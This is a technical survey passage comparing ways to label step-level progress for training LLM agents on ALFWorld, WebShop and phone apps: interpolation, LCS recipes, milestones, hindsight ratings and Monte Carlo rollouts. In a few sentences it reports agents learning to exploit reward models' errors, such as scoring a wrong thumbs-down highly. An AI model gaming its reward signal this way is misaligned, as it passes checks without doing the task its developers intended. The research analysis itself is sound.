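ALFWorld's hand-coded expert searches for objects without using their true locations. Shridhar and colleagues make "find the object" its first subgoal, and Yang, Tang and colleagues report that it checks receptacles in the order given by a table of where each type of object is usually found. It solved 122 of the 134 unseen games and 116 of 140 games in familiar rooms within 60 steps. Interpolation can use only the solved games, so if the expert failed some of the others because the object was hard to find, the longest searches are missing from the data.

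Other experts, such as TextWorld's engine and the planner used in ALFRED, do have hidden information. ALFRED's planner works from a symbolic description of the scene. In the potato episode that Shen and colleagues print, the expert first goes to countertop 3, where the potato is. A planner would typically do this, but an expert that had to search could also have tried that countertop first, so we can't tell from the episode which kind of expert produced it.

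If the expert knows where the target is, its trajectories contain no search. Only the random attempts then include opening an empty drawer, and these are labeled 0. Yet an agent without the expert's information has to search. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) compares two agents on 128 ALFWorld episodes. When both found the target, one had searched an average of 2.27 locations before finding it and the other 3.19. The agent that searched more locations also found the target more often (96.9% of episodes against 91.4%) and in fewer steps. A progress model trained on a planner's routes would have little basis for rewarding this better agent's search.

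If the expert searches, each search step gets a positive label, but the size of the label depends on luck. An expert that finds the potato in the first cabinet produces a short trajectory with large labels, and one that finds it in the tenth produces a long trajectory with small labels, even though the two could have been in the same position when they were searching.

Progress, measured by expected remaining work, can fall even when the agent makes no mistake. Suppose a potato is on the countertop with probability 0.8 and otherwise in one of nine equally likely cabinets. An agent that checks the countertop first can expect to find the potato in two visits (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6). This is the best first choice, but if the potato isn't there, the agent can expect to need five more visits. Each empty cabinet after that also carries information, and reduces the expected number of remaining visits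 by half a visit. Interpolated labels rise steadily throughout the search, even when the agent fails to find the potato on the countertop.

Choudhury and Sodhi tested how an agent's success changes as its teacher relies more on information hidden from the agent. The teacher, GPT-4o, was told which objects each ALFWorld task required, where they were and which actions were best. It corrected a smaller model's failed attempts, and the smaller model then trained on the corrections. Success was 73.1% when the corrections used very little of the hidden information and 91% when they used a moderate amount, but only 5.2% when they relied on it most. A command such as "go to drawer 4" is useful if the student knows the mug is there, but without that information it cannot learn when to follow the command.

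This mismatch, called the realizability gap, is the average difference between what the teacher does given the true state and what the best policy would do given only the history. The student copied actions, whereas a progress model scores them, so the damage to a progress model could be smaller. But the labels have the same flaw, because they reward walking straight to the right drawer, which the agent could have done only by guessing.

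### Why zero is a poor label for real failures

An agent that finds a potato, heats it and then puts it on the wrong table has done most of the task. *PROGRM* argues that linear labels are not useful for such attempts, and ALFWorld's goal conditions give an idea of how common these attempts are. When Shridhar and colleagues ran their agent in the visual simulator, it completed 16% of the heating tasks in unseen rooms but satisfied 39% of the goal conditions. Completed tasks satisfy every condition, so the failed attempts must have satisfied about 27% on average, and labeling their every step zero would discard that partial progress.

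Labeling the steps of failed attempts t/T as well doesn't solve the problem, because the last step of every failure would be labeled 1. Shen and colleagues include this rule as a baseline, and its average EPIC distance from their labels is 0.540, where 0 would be a perfect match.

Yang, Tang and colleagues avoid much of the problem by generating failures with a random policy, which makes so little progress that a label of zero is nearly right. In their tests, it solved only one of 134 games. But a real agent fails differently. Their agent, Jev, is a model that assigns a probability to each available command without writing out any reasoning. Playing alone, it failed 92 of the 134 games. In 54 of those it ended up stuck, using at most three distinct commands in its last ten. None of the 133 random failures ended this way.

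Jev is an unusual agent, but other agents get stuck too. Shridhar and colleagues found that their agent repeated failed commands when it always chose the most likely words, and *PROGRM* describes phone agents that keep scrolling down to no effect.

Loops are also where a score that depends on elapsed time is most likely to go wrong. Under the formula t/(t + n), an agent that walks back and forth with a cold potato, always four actions from the goal, would be labeled 0.33 at step 2 and 0.92 at step 46. Testing would be needed to show whether a trained model extrapolates this far, but data from efficient experts and random wandering would do little to prevent it, because a random policy rarely repeats itself for long and the expert has no reason to.

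Jev's other typical error would be just as hard to catch. It tends to choose commands that mention something in the task description. Told to put a clean butterknife in a drawer, it picked up an unwashed knife and went straight to the drawer. At steps like this, where something else had to be done first but the task's wording suggested a different command, 89% of its errors were commands that named an object or place from the task.

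A progress model needs to give this trip to the drawer a low score. But in expert trajectories the knife is always clean when it reaches the drawer, and in random ones the agent seldom brings a knife there. The model can therefore separate the two sets by whether the log is about knives and drawers, regardless of whether the knife is clean. This shortcut would guide an agent poorly. Yang, Tang and colleagues tested a simple rule that chose commands by how many words the commands and their predicted results shared with the task, and it solved at most 18 of the 134 games.

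Collecting failures from the agent itself would fix the mismatch, but zero would then no longer be an acceptable label. The two assumptions about failures conflict, because the attempts for which zero is accurate are the least like those the model will have to score.

### Sharing the final reward equally

Wang and colleagues ran what looks like a direct test of interpolation. They trained agents on ALFWorld with PPO and varied only the reward for each step. Their "Mean" condition divided the final reward equally among all the steps of an attempt, and another condition gave each step a random reward between 0 and 1. Both did about as well as plain PPO with its single reward at the end, or worse. Their learned step rewards did better than all three.

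Equal shares are the step-to-step gains of t/T. In a successful attempt of T steps, the label rises at each step by

t/T − (t − 1)/T = 1/T

which is the share that "Mean" pays out. A failed attempt pays nothing at any step, which matches a flat label of zero. The experiment therefore does show that spreading a success evenly over the steps that led to it adds no useful information.

Interpolation can even remove some of the learning signal. With a single final reward and no discounting, every action in a successful attempt is followed by a return of 1. If the reward is instead split equally across steps, the return after each action shrinks as the episode goes on, because it excludes the shares already given to earlier steps. In a six-step success, heating the potato at step 4 is followed by a return of 0.50, and placing it on the table at step 6 by only 0.17. If the agent had abandoned the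 task at step 6 instead, the return would have been 0. Equal shares therefore reduce the gap between a good and a bad final action from 1 to 0.17, and using a critic to subtract the expected return does not restore it.

But "Mean" involves no progress model. Once an attempt is over, it divides the outcome equally among the steps the agent took. A model trained on expert labels scores each step before the outcome is known, based on how the situation compares with those an expert went through. It could give a detour no credit and reward the first four steps of an attempt that later fails. It could also make errors that "Mean" cannot, such as giving a high score to a failure. The poor result for "Mean" is evidence against dividing credit equally within an agent's own successes, but only weak evidence for or against a model trained on t/T.

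### The case for interpolating anyway

The main attraction of interpolation is that it takes little labor or computation. The alternatives require somebody to judge each step, or many attempts from the middle of an episode to see how often they succeed. For an eight-step trajectory, about the average length of an ALFWorld episode in the data of Wang and colleagues, interpolation needs eight divisions. Ten rollouts from every step would add 280 actions, each requiring a call to a language model, even if each rollout finished as quickly as the expert.

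Rollouts from the middle of an episode also require restoring the environment to that point. *PROGRM* notes that simulators for graphical interfaces are heavy and often can't restore an earlier state quickly. Restoring is awkward even in ALFWorld, which is pure text, because it keeps the game state inside a C library. Yang, Tang and colleagues could not simply copy a game from their Python program, so they had the operating system duplicate the whole process once for every available command. This took about three seconds per decision, compared with 0.4 seconds for a call to Jev. Interpolation needs only the log of a finished episode, so it also works on logs from people or from environments that no longer exist.

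The labels also track progress better when averaged across experts than they do individually. Suppose every expert passes through the same stages in the same order. The label then rises from each stage to the next in every trajectory, so the average label must rise too, however much the trajectories differ in length. For the two potato experts, the averages from "potato in hand" onwards are 0.52, 0.64, 0.76, 0.88 and 1.00, which are in the correct order and evenly spaced. A model that could not use elapsed time would learn these averages. Reading the full history helps the model fit the individual labels, but in this example it makes the model's estimates of progress worse.

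Short procedural tasks come closest to this favourable case. WebShop episodes in Wang and colleagues' data average only 3.6 turns, which leaves little room for a long detour. Most purchases also go through the same stages, and the differences between them tend to average out over many shoppers. As episodes grow longer and involve more searching, the individual errors grow and the stages become harder to match across episodes. *PROGRM* keeps the even spacing but counts only the key steps that successful attempts at a task have in common, so searching an empty cabinet no longer changes the label.

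## Labelling the steps that mattered

A labelling method has to tell detours from necessary steps to give detours less credit, but the log of one successful attempt doesn't show which is which. A developer can compare several successful attempts at the same task, since a step that occurs in all of them is less likely to be a detour. Alternatively, a language model can read a finished attempt and rate how far the agent had got at each step. *PROGRM* compares attempts, while *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains the agent itself to do the rating.

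### Extracting a recipe from successful attempts

The longest common subsequence (LCS) of two trajectories is the longest list of actions that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. *PROGRM* uses it to find out what successful attempts share. Because a task often has more than one good solution, the method first sorts the successes into groups by their similarity,

Sim(A, B) = SoftLCS(A, B) / min(|A|, |B|)

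where |A| is the number of actions in A. Any two trajectories in a group must have a similarity above 0.6. The LCS is "soft" because some matches count for less than 1. Two identical clicks count as 1, two pieces of typed text count according to how similar their meanings are, and two "do nothing" actions count as 0.4.

The LCS of each group becomes its recipe. An exact calculation for many trajectories at once would take too long, so the method takes the LCS of the first two, then the LCS of that result and the third, and so on. To label a further trajectory T, it picks the recipe L with the highest completion ratio,

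CR(T; L) = |LCS(T, L)| / |L|

The key steps of T are those that match the recipe. A key step that matches position κ in the recipe gets the label κ/|L|, and every other step gets the label of the last key step before it.

Suppose three agents have put a hot potato on the dining table in the same kitchen. One did it in six commands. The others used the same six but also opened an empty cabinet or walked to the toaster. The recipe is then the six shared commands. Here are its labels for two new attempts, assuming a label of 0 before the first key step:

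| Step | Success with a detour | t/T | Recipe label | Failed attempt | Recipe label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to countertop 3 | 0.13 | 0.17 | go to cabinet 7 | 0.00 |
| 2 | take potato 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 | go to countertop 3 | 0.17 |
| 3 | go to fridge 1 | 0.38 | 0.33 | take potato 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | open fridge 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | go to microwave 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | go to microwave 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 | heat potato 1 | 0.67 |
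| 6 | heat potato 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 | go to countertop 1 | 0.67 |
| 7 | go to diningtable 1 | 0.88 | 0.83 | move potato 1 to countertop 1 | 0.67 |
| 8 | move potato 1 to diningtable 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | look | 0.67 |

The trip to the fridge earns nothing, and the failed attempt keeps credit for the four recipe steps it completed.

The progress model is a 7-billion-parameter language model, Qwen2.5-7B, with an output layer that produces a number between 0 and 1. It reads the instruction, the past actions and the current screen, and is trained on the labels with a cross-entropy loss. Its predictions can fall during a trajectory, although the labels never do. In one example, the predicted progress drops when the agent presses "back" after a search, probably because the resulting screen looks like one from an earlier stage of the task. The prediction then recovers.

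### What a recipe takes for granted

Progress is still uniform along the recipe, so walking to the microwave counts as much as heating the potato.

The method also needs several different successes for each task. With only one, the recipe is the whole trajectory and the labels are t/T again. If an agent repeats the same unnecessary step in every success, that step becomes part of the recipe. *PROGRM* collected 7,725 attempts from two language models and added handwritten solutions for tasks that neither model had solved.

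Actions other than typed text match only if they are identical. Suppose another agent finds potato 2 in the fridge, heats it and puts it on the table in seven commands. This solution shares only "go to microwave 1" and "go to diningtable 1" with the six-command solution, a similarity of 2/6, or 0.33. The two solutions therefore go into separate groups, each of which needs its own successes. Dropping the object numbers would raise the similarity to 0.83. This clean-up is fairly easy in text environments, but someone has to decide which differences matter.

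The fixed order is a problem in WebShop, where one shopper may choose the colour before the size and another the size before the colour. Both choices are necessary, but a common subsequence can contain only one of them, so the recipe leaves out a step that every successful shopper took.

The labelling rule can also give too high a label when an agent skips a step. An agent that puts a cold potato on the dining table matches positions 1, 2, 5 and 6 of the recipe. Its completion ratio is 4/6, but its last action gets the label 6/6, or 1.00, the same as a success. The published rule makes no exception for failed attempts. Dividing the number of matched steps by the length of the recipe would give 0.67 instead.

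### The test on a phone app

The developers tested the method on phone navigation tasks in the app of WikiHow, a site of how-to articles, but not on ALFWorld or WebShop. They chose WikiHow because its environment rewards intermediate milestones, so they could train a second progress model on known key steps and compare it with the one trained on recipes. Every agent started from the same supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts, and three were then trained by reinforcement learning, each with a different reward model. The last two columns compare each reward model's evaluations of whole episodes with the environment's.

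| Training | Success on 150 tasks | Tasks solved | Reward model's accuracy | Failures it accepted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| supervised fine-tuning only | 56.00% | 84 | – | – |
| with an ORM | 58.67% | 88 | 73% | 33 of 62 |
| with recipe labels | 59.33% | 89 | 91% | 11 of 61 |
| with environment milestones | 62.00% | 93 | 94% | 2 of 57 |

The agent solved one more task with recipe labels than with the ORM, and five more with environment milestones. With 150 tasks and a success rate near 60%, the standard error of a single result is about six tasks, so neither gap is good evidence of a better agent. Training longer with the milestone model added eight tasks, more than the largest difference between the three reward models.

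The gaps in accuracy are much larger. The ORM accepted more than half of the failures it judged. But the number of true successes in each row equals the number of tasks solved by the agent trained with that model, so each model seems to have judged only its own agent's episodes. The accuracies therefore come from different episodes and include any errors that an agent had learned to exploit. For example, agents trained with the ORM or the recipe model sometimes gave an article a thumbs-down when told to give it a thumbs-up, and both models sometimes scored this highly.

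At the milestones, the recipe model's progress estimates were off by 0.126 on average, compared with 0.171 for the ORM and 0.036 for the milestone model. This comparison favours the milestone model because the correct answers came from the same evenly spaced milestones as its training labels. Still, the recipe model's larger error suggests that the LCS missed some key steps or included false ones.

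### Key steps in ALFWorld and WebShop

The output of a text environment often shows when the agent has completed a key step. ALFWorld, for example, prints a message when the agent heats an object. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses this output to identify milestones instead of comparing successes. Its detector registers object changes in ALFWorld and, in WebShop, page changes that lead towards the target product. During ordinary GRPO training on ALFWorld, 39% to 47% of the sampled attempts reached at least one milestone but failed the task, so they received no reward.

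The method rewards every action that leads up to a milestone, with larger rewards for the actions closest to it. It also compares each stretch of an attempt only with other attempts that reached the same milestone. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, success rose from 72.8% under GRPO to 91.4% on ALFWorld, and from 56.8% to 75.6% on WebShop. GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same observation in different attempts, is a fairer baseline, and it reached 86.1% and 65.0% without milestones. The results are evidence for rewarding key steps in text environments, but not for learning to recognise them, because the method detects milestones with a set of rules for each environment.

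*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) needs neither the rules nor several successes. GPT-4o reads one successful attempt, writes a short list of milestones, and revises the list when the agent finds a better route. A small model then compares a description of each action with the next milestone and counts a match if their meanings are close enough. The small model agreed with human judgements on 81.3% of 500 pairs and took 11 seconds, while GPT-4o agreed on 85.4% and took about 780 seconds.

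Zheng and colleagues tested these milestones with three training algorithms, comparing them with the outcome reward alone and with step scores from GPT-4o. With GRPO, the milestones gave a success rate of 78.1% on ALFWorld, compared with 75.8% for the outcome reward and 76.6% for GPT-4o's scores. On WebShop, the milestones gave 57.0%, the outcome reward 50.0% and GPT-4o's scores 51.7%. The milestones also gave the highest success rates in both environments with the other two algorithms. Their lead over GPT-4o's scores on ALFWorld ranged from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, so the benefit depends heavily on the algorithm.

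### Rating a finished attempt in hindsight

Ma and colleagues use no recipes or milestones. Their method, RePro, started from a pilot study in which two large models shopped on 256 WebShop tasks without any training. In most conditions, the model wrote a progress estimate from 0 to 100% before each action:

| Condition | DeepSeek-V4 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| no progress estimate | 35.9% | 44.1% |
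| model's own estimate | 33.6% | 29.3% |
| random number in place of the estimate | 31.2% | 32.4% |
| estimate made after reading examples rated in hindsight | 44.1% | 51.6% |
| estimate made after reading examples with random ratings | 37.9% | 48.4% |

The table doesn't quite support their conclusion that progress is informative in hindsight but harmful when an agent predicts it online. An agent that had read the examples still had to predict its own progress online, without knowing how its attempt would end. Seeing how other attempts had gone helped, and more than half of GPT-5.1's gain remained when the ratings in the examples were random. Examples with hindsight ratings did work better than those with random ratings for both models, by 6.2 and 3.2 points.

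RePro turns this into a training method for smaller models. At every step, the agent writes an online estimate p̃_t. After the episode, the same model receives its actions, its estimates and the final outcome, and writes a new rating p_t for each step. It is prompted to start near 0, end near 100 if the attempt succeeded, and generally not lower the rating between steps.

Small models do this poorly without preparation, so Ma and colleagues begin with a supervised warm-up. They take successful episodes from agents trained with GiGPO and have DeepSeek-V4 rate each step. DeepSeek-V4 is told that the episode succeeded. They then fine-tune the small model to reproduce both the actions and the ratings. The warm-up contains no failed episodes, so the model has to learn to rate failures without examples.

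Reinforcement learning follows, with ratings rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The reward for step t is

r_t = environment reward + β (p_(t+1) − p_t) + (α/T) max(0, 1 − |p_t − p̃_t|) + format terms

with β = 0.1 and α = 0.2. The β term is reward shaping: it pays the agent for a rise in the hindsight rating. The α term is the alignment reward, which is highest when the online estimate equals the hindsight rating. The implementation adds a further reward of up to 0.3 when the two sequences are correlated, and the format terms penalise malformed ratings.

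The progress reward adds up to at most 0.1 over an episode because its positive and negative amounts cancel, whereas a successful episode earns at least 9 from the environment. The progress reward should therefore matter most when all the attempts at a task fail and the environment's reward doesn't distinguish between them.

The alignment reward has a weakness because the same model produces both sets of numbers. They agree most easily when the hindsight ratings are predictable. A steady rise from 0 to 100 is very predictable and would also earn the correlation reward.

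### How much RePro gained, and from what

Ma and colleagues compare RePro with plain GiGPO and with three simpler uses of progress estimates. In the "prompt only" condition, the agent writes online estimates but gets no reward for them. A second condition adds a penalty for badly formatted estimates, and the third uses the online estimate as the reward for the step. The table gives success rates averaged over ten consecutive checkpoints. Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets, already gives a small reward for each box.

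| Environment and model | GiGPO | Prompt only | Format penalty | Online estimate as reward | RePro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 59.8 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.5 | 76.1 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 63.6 | 68.2 | 71.7 | 70.9 | 79.7 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 71.8 | 74.7 | 75.6 | 70.6 | 80.5 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 84.4 | 78.5 | 88.1 | 65.6 | 96.0 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-7B | 90.1 | 91.4 | 97.8 | 96.6 | 97.5 |
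| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 76.1 | 74.1 | 79.2 | 80.1 | 81.6 |

RePro leads clearly on WebShop and with the small model on ALFWorld. With the larger model on ALFWorld, the format penalty alone does as well, without hindsight. On Sokoban, RePro leads the online estimate by 1.6 points, or four of the 256 test puzzles. The WebShop result for the 1.5-billion-parameter model held up when Ma and colleagues repeated training with three random seeds. RePro averaged 76.2% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, while the prompt-only agent averaged 65.8% with a standard deviation of 8.7.

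RePro also had an advantage that the other agents lacked, because its warm-up imitated agents that reinforcement learning had already trained. The most useful ablation gives the same warm-up to an agent that then trains with ordinary GiGPO. These are WebShop success rates at each run's best checkpoint:

| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| prompt only | 73.4 | 71.9 | 78.9 |
| warm-up only | 0.0 | 28.5 | 61.7 |
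| warm-up, then GiGPO | 75.0 | 78.9 | 79.7 |
| RePro without warm-up | unstable | unstable | 80.1 |
| RePro | 81.3 | 84.0 | 84.8 |

With the same warm-up, the retrospective part of RePro adds 5 to 6 percentage points, or 13 to 16 of the 256 test tasks. For the 3-billion-parameter model, more than half of the total gain over the prompt-only agent came with the warm-up. After the warm-up alone, the smallest model never succeeds, and the largest does worse than with prompting alone. Without the warm-up, however, the two smaller models don't train reliably.

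The ablation does not show which reward produced the remaining 5 to 6 points, because RePro adds progress, alignment and format rewards together and Ma and colleagues did not remove them one at a time. They also did not train an agent with random hindsight ratings or with t/T in place of the ratings, although their pilot study had included the random-ratings control.

### Better ratings, or ratings that fit the outcome

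A model that reads the whole log can rate a step using information the agent didn't have when it acted, such as whether a drawer contained the potato or that a trip to the toaster didn't help. The fact that the attempt succeeded provides much less information about any particular step, but it makes plausible ratings easy to write. A model could ignore every action, divide the range from 0 to 100 evenly among the steps, and still satisfy all of the prompt's guidelines for a successful attempt.

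RePro's ratings of successful WebShop attempts come close to this. Ma and colleagues fit a straight line to the ratings in each attempt and report R², the share of the variation that the line explains. It averages 0.97 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.95 for the 3-billion one and 0.78 for the smallest. One successful attempt that they print has ratings of 0, 10, 33, 50, 50, 50 and 100, with two flat steps while the agent reconfirms its choices. Its R² is 0.88, so most of the two larger models' successes must have had straighter ratings.

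Ratings that follow a straight line may be accurate, because many WebShop purchases are short and contain no detour. But they give each step of a successful attempt an almost equal share of the outcome, and equal shares did no better than plain PPO when Wang, Leong and colleagues tried them on ALFWorld. So if the ratings help, they probably help mostly in failed attempts. There, the larger two models' ratings follow a straight line less closely (R² of 0.61 and 0.79) and fall by more than ten points at some step in 31% and 20% of attempts, which suggests that these models recognise some setbacks.

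Ma and colleagues measure rating quality mainly by the average gap between the ratings of successful and failed attempts over the first 15 steps. RePro's gaps are 6, 32 and 11 points for the three model sizes, while the prompt-only agents' gaps lie between −1 and 2. But RePro's figures use hindsight ratings from a model that knew the outcome, while the prompt-only agents' figures use online estimates. A model that knows the outcome could produce a gap simply by giving successes higher ratings. Shorter attempts also keep their last rating up to step 15, so the final rating of a five-step success counts 11 times.

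An accurate rater should not always produce a large gap. Suppose two agents find the right shoes and choose the right colour, but one then picks the wrong size. Their ratings should be equal until they choose a size. If knowledge of the failure also lowers that agent's earlier ratings, the measured gap grows but the ratings become less accurate.

Ma and colleagues also report that in 91.5% of training rollouts, rises in the rating correlate with the estimated advantage of the step. This is weak support, because the advantage is computed from a reward that already includes those rises. They acknowledge that the benchmarks have no correct progress labels for intermediate steps. ALFWorld's goal conditions would provide a partial check. The model could rate the same attempts with and without seeing the outcome, and the more accurate ratings would follow the goal conditions more closely. Without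 such a test, the evidence that RePro works as a training method is stronger than the evidence that its ratings are accurate.

Hindsight doesn't have to take the form of a written rating. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, show the policy how a successful attempt ended and measure how probable it then finds each action that it took. In theory, the credit for an action should depend on the ratio

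ρ_t = h(a_t | s_t, ending) / π(a_t | s_t)

where h is the probability of the action given the ending and π is its ordinary probability. A ratio above 1 means that knowing the ending makes the action more likely. *RELACE* (2026) also scores recorded actions this way, but its ALFWorld prompt replaces the task with an instruction to reach the final observation. That question makes sense for a failed attempt as well, since the prompt needn't say whether the ending was a success.

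Tan and colleagues replace the denominator with the average of the hindsight probabilities over the whole attempt, so the ratio no longer compares a command's probability with and without knowledge of the ending. Suppose the average is 0.80. A routine command with a probability of 0.95 whether or not the ending is known should have a ratio of 1, but gets 1.19. A lucky choice of drawer whose probability rises from 0.10 to 0.60 once the ending is known should have a ratio of 6, but gets 0.75. The method can therefore give the routine step more credit than the one that found the object.

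With a 7-billion-parameter model, it still reached 91.4% success on ALFWorld and 73.8% on WebShop, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% under GRPO. The average WebShop attempt was also two steps shorter than under GRPO. GiGPO, which does not use hindsight, reached 90.8% on ALFWorld and 72.8% on WebShop.

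## Estimating the chance of success from rollouts

Recipes and hindsight ratings score a step from the log of a finished attempt. A developer who can still run the environment can instead let the agent act many times and count how often a step leads to success. If the agent heats the potato in ten attempts and completes the task in nine of them, 0.9 is a Monte Carlo estimate (an average over random samples) of Q, the action value of heating. Nobody has to decide which steps matter. The number estimates how likely the policy that made the attempts is to succeed, not how much of the task is complete.

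### Pooling attempts that share a history

Choudhury's AgentPRM takes its counts from complete attempts. The current policy plays the same training tasks several times. For each pair of a history s and an action a, a lookup table stores the set G(s, a) of attempts that went through it. The label is the average discounted return from that step on,

Q̂(s, a) = (1 / |G(s, a)|) × Σ_(attempts in G(s, a)) ( r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + … )

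which Choudhury then rescales to lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose an agent tries the hot-potato task eight times and succeeds five times. Without discounting, some of the labels might be:

| History | Action | Attempts | Successes | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | go to countertop 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| start | go to cabinet 7 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| at countertop 3 | take potato 1 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
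| at countertop 3 | go to fridge 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |

The starting state has an estimated value of 5/8, or 0.625, so going to the countertop has an estimated advantage of 0.175.

Two attempts share a history only if all their earlier commands and observations match. Choudhury describes 10,000 attempts per round on 3,257 training games, which is about three per game if they are spread evenly. Most histories beyond the first few steps must then occur only once, so the label is the discounted outcome of that one attempt. If the attempt succeeds, an unnecessary trip to the toaster gets almost as much credit as heating the potato. Any further averaging has to come from the PRM giving similar scores to similar histories.

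The PRM learns from these labels with the soft cross-entropy loss given earlier for progress labels, using Q̂ as the target. As written, the loss gives a label based on one attempt the same weight as a label based on eight. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) warns that a model trained on ratios from a few continuations can overfit to sampling noise, and proposes training on the count, K successes in N attempts. For a model that outputs a single probability, the likelihood of the count gives the same loss multiplied by N, so the main effect in Choudhury's setting would be to give more weight to labels based on more attempts.

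### Three rounds of improvement on ALFWorld

Once the PRM is trained, the policy changes to score well on it. Round i looks for the policy that maximises

E[ Q(s, a) ] − β KL( π ‖ π_(i−1) )

where the KL divergence measures how far the new policy's action probabilities have moved from those of the previous one. In practice the policy writes two responses to the same history, the PRM scores both, and training makes the better one more likely. The penalty is there because the PRM has only seen what π_(i−1) does. Its labels also go out of date as the policy improves, so each round begins with new rollouts.

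Choudhury ran three rounds with Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model that had first been trained on supervised examples. In the last column below, the agent writes 16 candidate responses at every turn and acts on the one the latest available PRM scores highest. The test set is ALFWorld's 134 unseen games.

| Policy | Success | Average actions | Success with best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the first round | 64.9% | 14.9 | 67.9% |
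| after round 1 | 73.9% | 14.0 | 84.3% |
| after round 2 | 85.8% | 12.6 | 88.8% |
| after round 3 | 88.1% | 12.7 | 91.0% |

The rise from 64.9% to 85.8% is 28 more games, too large a gain to attribute to chance. The third round added three games and choosing among 16 responses added another four. With 134 games, neither gain is clearly more than noise. Best-of-16 selection uses the same first PRM in the top two rows, but it adds 3 points for the original policy and 10 for the improved one. A scorer can only choose among the actions that the policy proposes, and the improved policy probably proposes good ones more often.

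It is unclear how much data these results took. Choudhury's set-up uses 10,000 rollouts per round, but a later comparison lists 70,000 for the same success rates. The difference matters because in a separate test with 10,000 rollouts, the policy eventually learned to exploit the PRM's errors and its success rate fell.

Both uses of the PRM only compare responses to the same history, so Choudhury also tried training it with a relative loss, which applies the Bradley–Terry loss to pairs of actions from the same history whose labels differ by at least a set margin. With 70,000 rollouts, the absolute and relative losses led to similar success rates. However, the relative loss had less training data, because a history that occurs only once provides no pair, so this result doesn't show that the two losses would do equally well on the same number of examples.

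### Fresh continuations from every step

When few runs share a history, a developer can create more that do by returning the environment to a chosen step and letting the agent finish the task from there N times. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced this way of labelling steps for mathematical reasoning. Its soft label is the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer, and its hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise.

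*Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (Xiong, Song and colleagues, 2024) used the soft version on WebShop and ALFWorld, with five continuations from each step. The agent follows an expert trajectory up to some step and then chooses its own action. If that action has a sufficiently lower label than the expert's, and the agent's attempt ends with a lower reward, the attempt and the rest of the expert trajectory become a training pair. Five continuations give a rough estimate, with a standard error of 0.22 when the true chance is 0.5. Xiong and colleagues checked the labels against a hand-written rule that scores WebShop's intermediate pages. The labels ordered up to 82% of the pairs the same way as the rule, and were more accurate with a stronger model or more continuations.

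The resulting agent, based on Llama 2 7B, earned an average reward of 71.3 on WebShop, compared with 67.4 for a method that contrasts only whole attempts. On ALFWorld's unseen games, the agent scored 74.7 and the other method 72.4, a difference of three games. Removing the step-level comparison lowered the agent's scores to 66.4 on WebShop and 70.2 on ALFWorld, so the step labels seem to help, though training took about three times as long as with whole attempts alone.

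Measuring small differences between labels takes far more continuations. *ATLaS* (2025), which looks for the critical steps in an agent's trajectory, counts a step as critical when its estimated value difference exceeds 0.1. Near a success rate of 0.5, the difference between two averages of 20 continuations each has a standard error of 0.16, which is larger than that threshold.

### Why one success is too little evidence

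Xi and colleagues follow the hard version when they construct Monte Carlo labels for comparison with their own method. They run 16 continuations from each step and set the label to 1 if any succeeds. If the true chance of success is p and the continuations are independent, a step gets the label 1 with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

which grows quickly with N:

| True chance of success | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 |
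|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 0.50 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Suppose a shopping agent that buys the first product it sees gets the right one in 20% of cases, and one that first checks the description does so in 90%. With 16 continuations, the hard label would be 1 in 97% of cases for opening the first product without reading on, and almost always 1 for checking the description. The soft label would average 0.20 for the first action and 0.90 for the second, without requiring any more continuations.

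Sampling more rollouts can make hard labels less accurate. Wang, Li and colleagues labeled 160 steps of school mathematics by hand and found that the hard labels agreed with theirs 86% of the time at N = 4 and less often as N grew, while the soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones. However, PRMs trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well, and *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) recommends hard labels on the grounds that a correct line of working should have the label 1, while the soft label falls below 1 whenever the model makes a mistake later on.

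That argument depends on steps being correct or incorrect. In mathematics, a hard label records whether the right answer is still reachable, and a wrong line often makes it unreachable. In ALFWorld, almost no action makes success unreachable. After walking to the toaster or opening an empty drawer, a competent agent will still succeed in at least one of 16 continuations, so detours and necessary steps both get the label 1. Even in mathematics, *GenPRM* (2025) reports many wrong steps with at least one successful continuation, which a hard label would mark as correct. It instead compares the success rate after a step with the rate before it.

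Fresh continuations also take more computation as tasks get longer. If each continuation takes as many actions as the original attempt had left, running N continuations from every step of a T-action attempt needs up to (T − 1)/2 times as many actions as N complete attempts. This ratio is up to 2.5 for a six-turn episode and 9.5 for a twenty-turn one.

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces this computation with a binary search. It tests the middle of a solution, decides which half contains the first error, and repeats the test in that half, so the number of tested steps grows with the logarithm of the solution's length. The search assumes that success is possible before the error and impossible after it. But an agent's chance of success can fall when it takes the wrong object and recover when it puts the object back, so there may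 be no single point to find. The search would therefore suit a mistake that can't be undone, such as buying too early in WebShop, better than most mistakes in ALFWorld, which the agent can reverse.

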